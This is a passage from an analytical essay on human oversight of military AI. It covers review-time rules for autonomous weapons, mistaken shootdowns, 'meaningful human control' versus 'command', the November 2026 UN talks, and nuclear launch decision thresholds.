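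A bigger weakness is that the clock starts when the machine makes its recommendation, when the officer may be busy with another track. A track that has waited 15 seconds in the queue has met the requirement before anyone looks at it, and the officer can then approve it in half a second. The rule would therefore protect least when the officer is most overloaded. A cap on the number of targets each reviewer handles per hour would address the overload more directly. ARI also doesn't specify what the machine does if the officer doesn't respond. If it fires after five seconds of silence, the officer only has a veto, whereas if it holds fire, the officer must approve the shot after a minimum wait.

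The exclusion for incoming munitions causes another problem because it depends on classifying an object as a munition, and that classification may be wrong. The table shows how the exclusion applies to the mistaken shootdowns described earlier.

| Incident | What the crew or software took the aircraft for | Would the five seconds have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | Fighter aircraft | Yes, but the captain had longer anyway |
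| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | Probably not |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Probably not |
| F/A-18s, 2024 | Anti-ship cruise missiles | Probably not |

ARI uses the Tornado as an example. According to ARI, the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds, and a five-second minimum would not necessarily have saved the aircraft. The minimum would not have applied anyway under the classification the battery was using.

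Without the exclusion, the rule could use up all of the five or six seconds a Phalanx has. Even with it, some cases are awkward. A drone flying at 50 metres per second that appears 400 metres from a patrol arrives in eight seconds. The patrol's software needs two seconds to classify it and the gun needs two to hit it, which leaves four, so a five-second pause makes the defence useless. The gun may fire at once if the drone is built to crash into its target, because it then probably counts as a munition, but a drone that drops a grenade and flies home is a platform, so the patrol needs a waiver.

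ARI concedes that an adversary without such a rule would gain some tempo, and relies on waivers to limit the harm. A waiver for one raid would leave the rule in place elsewhere, but a commander who expects drones every day has good reason to waive it for the whole deployment. The five-second pause is also far too short for a proper check of a planned strike, where pausing does almost no harm.

### Human dominance

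Ryseff argues that the human should be the dominant partner because software doesn't understand context. It may find a battalion of enemy vehicles in an image, but it won't understand why their commander put them there or what they have been told to do. He also thinks developers should train AI to do what people do badly. A program that spots only well-hidden roadside bombs may help a team more than one that finds many bombs a soldier would have seen anyway. Ryseff doesn't establish his claim that an algorithm will never understand which adversaries to defeat, or why, which is a prediction about all future software. His practical point about current teams is easier to defend.

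The National Academies committee, which also favours human authority, expects AI to remain inadequate on its own in many complex and novel situations for the foreseeable future. But it warns against treating people as independent judges of AI advice, because the AI's accuracy affects their own decisions. It expects human-AI teams to outperform their members only if the people can predict the AI's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions using its input and control it in time. A short response window can make timely control impossible.

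The best examples for the position come from ground combat. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a child crouching beside a road in a war-torn city. The child could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. People use social cues and context to judge which it is, while software compares pixels with learned patterns. Ramos grants that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace.

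In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised his platoon to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. The fire hit the wrong place and wounded two American Rangers. Ramos thinks that AI might have flagged contradictions in the evidence, but that a person should still have decided. The episode supports the first claim but can't support the second, since the human decision was the one that failed. Flight 655 and the Gettysburg shootdown also show that the sky over the sea can be confusing.

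### Control and command

Campaigners for tighter rules usually ask for "meaningful human control". No treaty defines it, but most versions share four elements, which Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, take from earlier reviews:

- The operator has enough training and clear enough information to make informed decisions.
- The operator can intervene, and has time to understand the situation before doing so.
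- Designers have tested the weapon thoroughly, and it behaves predictably.
- Somebody is accountable for it at every stage from design to retirement.

This list is harder to satisfy than "appropriate levels of human judgment". An officer who has two seconds to approve a strike on an unfamiliar target does not meet the requirement for time, even if the log records an approval.

Hepworth and colleagues object that direct control defeats the purpose of autonomy. An enemy can jam the link between operator and weapon, and requiring a person to oversee every action gives up the speed that made the machine worth having. These objections are strongest against forms of direct control that demand constant supervision. A supporter of direct control can answer that commanders also control a weapon by limiting it to a small area, a short time and one kind of target. These limits keep working when the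 link fails.

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" as an alternative, which builds on that kind of prior limit. It comes from mission command, in which a commander states an operation's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. A machine would receive authority in the same way. The philosopher Kate Devitt had earlier used the phrase for a related idea, modelled on the directives in which patients set out what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak. In her version, a commander would specify beforehand what a weapon may do in a range of situations.

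The comparison with human subordinates is only partly convincing. Hepworth and colleagues' own table, drawn from earlier work, marks mutual trust as inapplicable to machines, and marks shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative as both applicable and inapplicable. A lieutenant who arrives at a reported barracks and finds a hospital will realise that the order no longer fits its purpose, but a drone will detect the problem only if its designers gave it a reliable way to recognise hospitals. The enemy may also be trying to defeat that recognition method.

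Their answer on accountability is stronger. They argue that someone is always responsible, because commanders and designers make a chain of decisions before any weapon acts. That may settle whom to hold to account after a wrongful strike, but it does not prevent one. A commander who delegates authority in advance needs good evidence of how the machine behaves in the conditions it will meet, and the earlier calculations showed that such evidence is hard to get against an adaptive enemy.

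### When the human step loses the contest

Some writers think that requiring a human decision can lead to defeat. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that AI can shrink the time needed to observe and assess a situation almost to nothing, but as long as a person decides, the whole cycle runs at human speed. On this view, an adversary who removes the human decision will be orders of magnitude faster.

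Its best evidence comes from computer security. An industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That time fell below one year in about 2021, below one month in 2025, and below one week and then one day in 2026. If a repair waits overnight for someone to approve it, an attack may come first. A bad repair can usually be undone, so letting software install repairs without waiting for approval may be a reasonable risk.

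The piece accepts that lethal decisions are different because a missile strike can't be undone, and it opposes rushing to make them fully autonomous. It is more critical of reviewers who can't verify what they approve, because they slow the machine down without making it safer. It recommends either narrowing the task until reviewers can verify the machine's decisions, or admitting that the machine decides and designing the safeguards accordingly.

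In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) try to keep most of the speed by letting machines sense, interpret and act at their own pace within limits that people set, while a person still controls the decision. Giving up that control would mean losing accountability for the use of force, which they call an unacceptable exchange. They write mainly about the contest over information and opinion, where responding within minutes is often fast enough. In missile defence, as in the earlier time budget, speeding up the machine steps before and after the person's decision would gain little.

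The contest argument is also much weaker for chosen tempo, because checking a fixed building for another hour does not usually let the enemy act first. A mistaken strike can also do strategic damage. The War on the Rocks commentary imagines a lawful strike on a commander who is secretly discussing a ceasefire, which would wreck the talks and strain the alliance. It proposes using AI to argue against each proposed target on legal, ethical and strategic grounds, but concedes that examining the AI's reasoning could use up the time it saves. I think the examination is worth that time for planned strikes, where the saved time was never urgently needed.

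### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. At the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, they gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an international instrument, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The experts will recommend what legal force the instrument should have, and a binding protocol is one possibility, according to the Turkish outlet Anews.

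The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution calling for negotiations that 163 states supported.

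Even a binding text might not require approval of each strike. Hepworth and colleagues note that the expert group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase leaves room for disagreement, as does the Pentagon's "appropriate". The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The ban would settle some cases without anyone having to measure how meaningful an operator's control was. But a text on autonomous weapons may not cover systems like Maven, because Maven proposes targets and a person formally approves them.

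### Nuclear launch

States have kept humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though they may have only minutes to decide. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take less than 15 minutes. Because some of that time is needed to detect the launch, brief the president and transmit an order, the president may have less than ten minutes to decide. US policy still requires a human decision, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was a political commitment and has no legal force.

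The costs explain why. Suppose a warning is real with probability q. Waiting for proof would cost L, the harm from losing missiles on the ground, and launching at a false alarm would cost C. Leaving aside whether retaliation is right at all, launching on the warning has the lower expected cost only if:

q × L > (1 − q) × C

If a mistaken nuclear war is 1,000 times as bad as losing those missiles, the warning has to be more than 99.9% certain. Early-warning systems have fallen well short of that. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Petrov used knowledge about how wars start that the system lacked, though one good decision doesn't prove that people are reliable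 under such pressure.

Survivable forces make L smaller. Missiles in silos stand at known coordinates, so a leader who waits may lose them. If a country has no others, L is very large. At a ratio of 10 instead of 1,000, a warning that is 91% certain would be enough to favour launching. Submarines hidden at sea can retaliate hours or days after an attack, so their country can wait for proof. They don't slow the incoming missiles, but they move the last moment for a response from before the impact to long after it. Waiting does not save anyone under those missiles, but it means the country doesn't have to act on a warning that may be false.

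A similar approach can work for a warship. A crew with long-range interceptors and a Phalanx as the last layer of defense can study a doubtful track for longer than a crew with only one chance to fire, provided that the Phalanx works.

The longer nuclear response window lasts only if someone with the authority to decide survives and can still reach the submarines. States therefore build protected command posts and communications aircraft, and settle in advance who takes over if a leader dies. Britain also prepares for the loss of its whole government. Each new prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of its missile submarines, with instructions on whether to retaliate.
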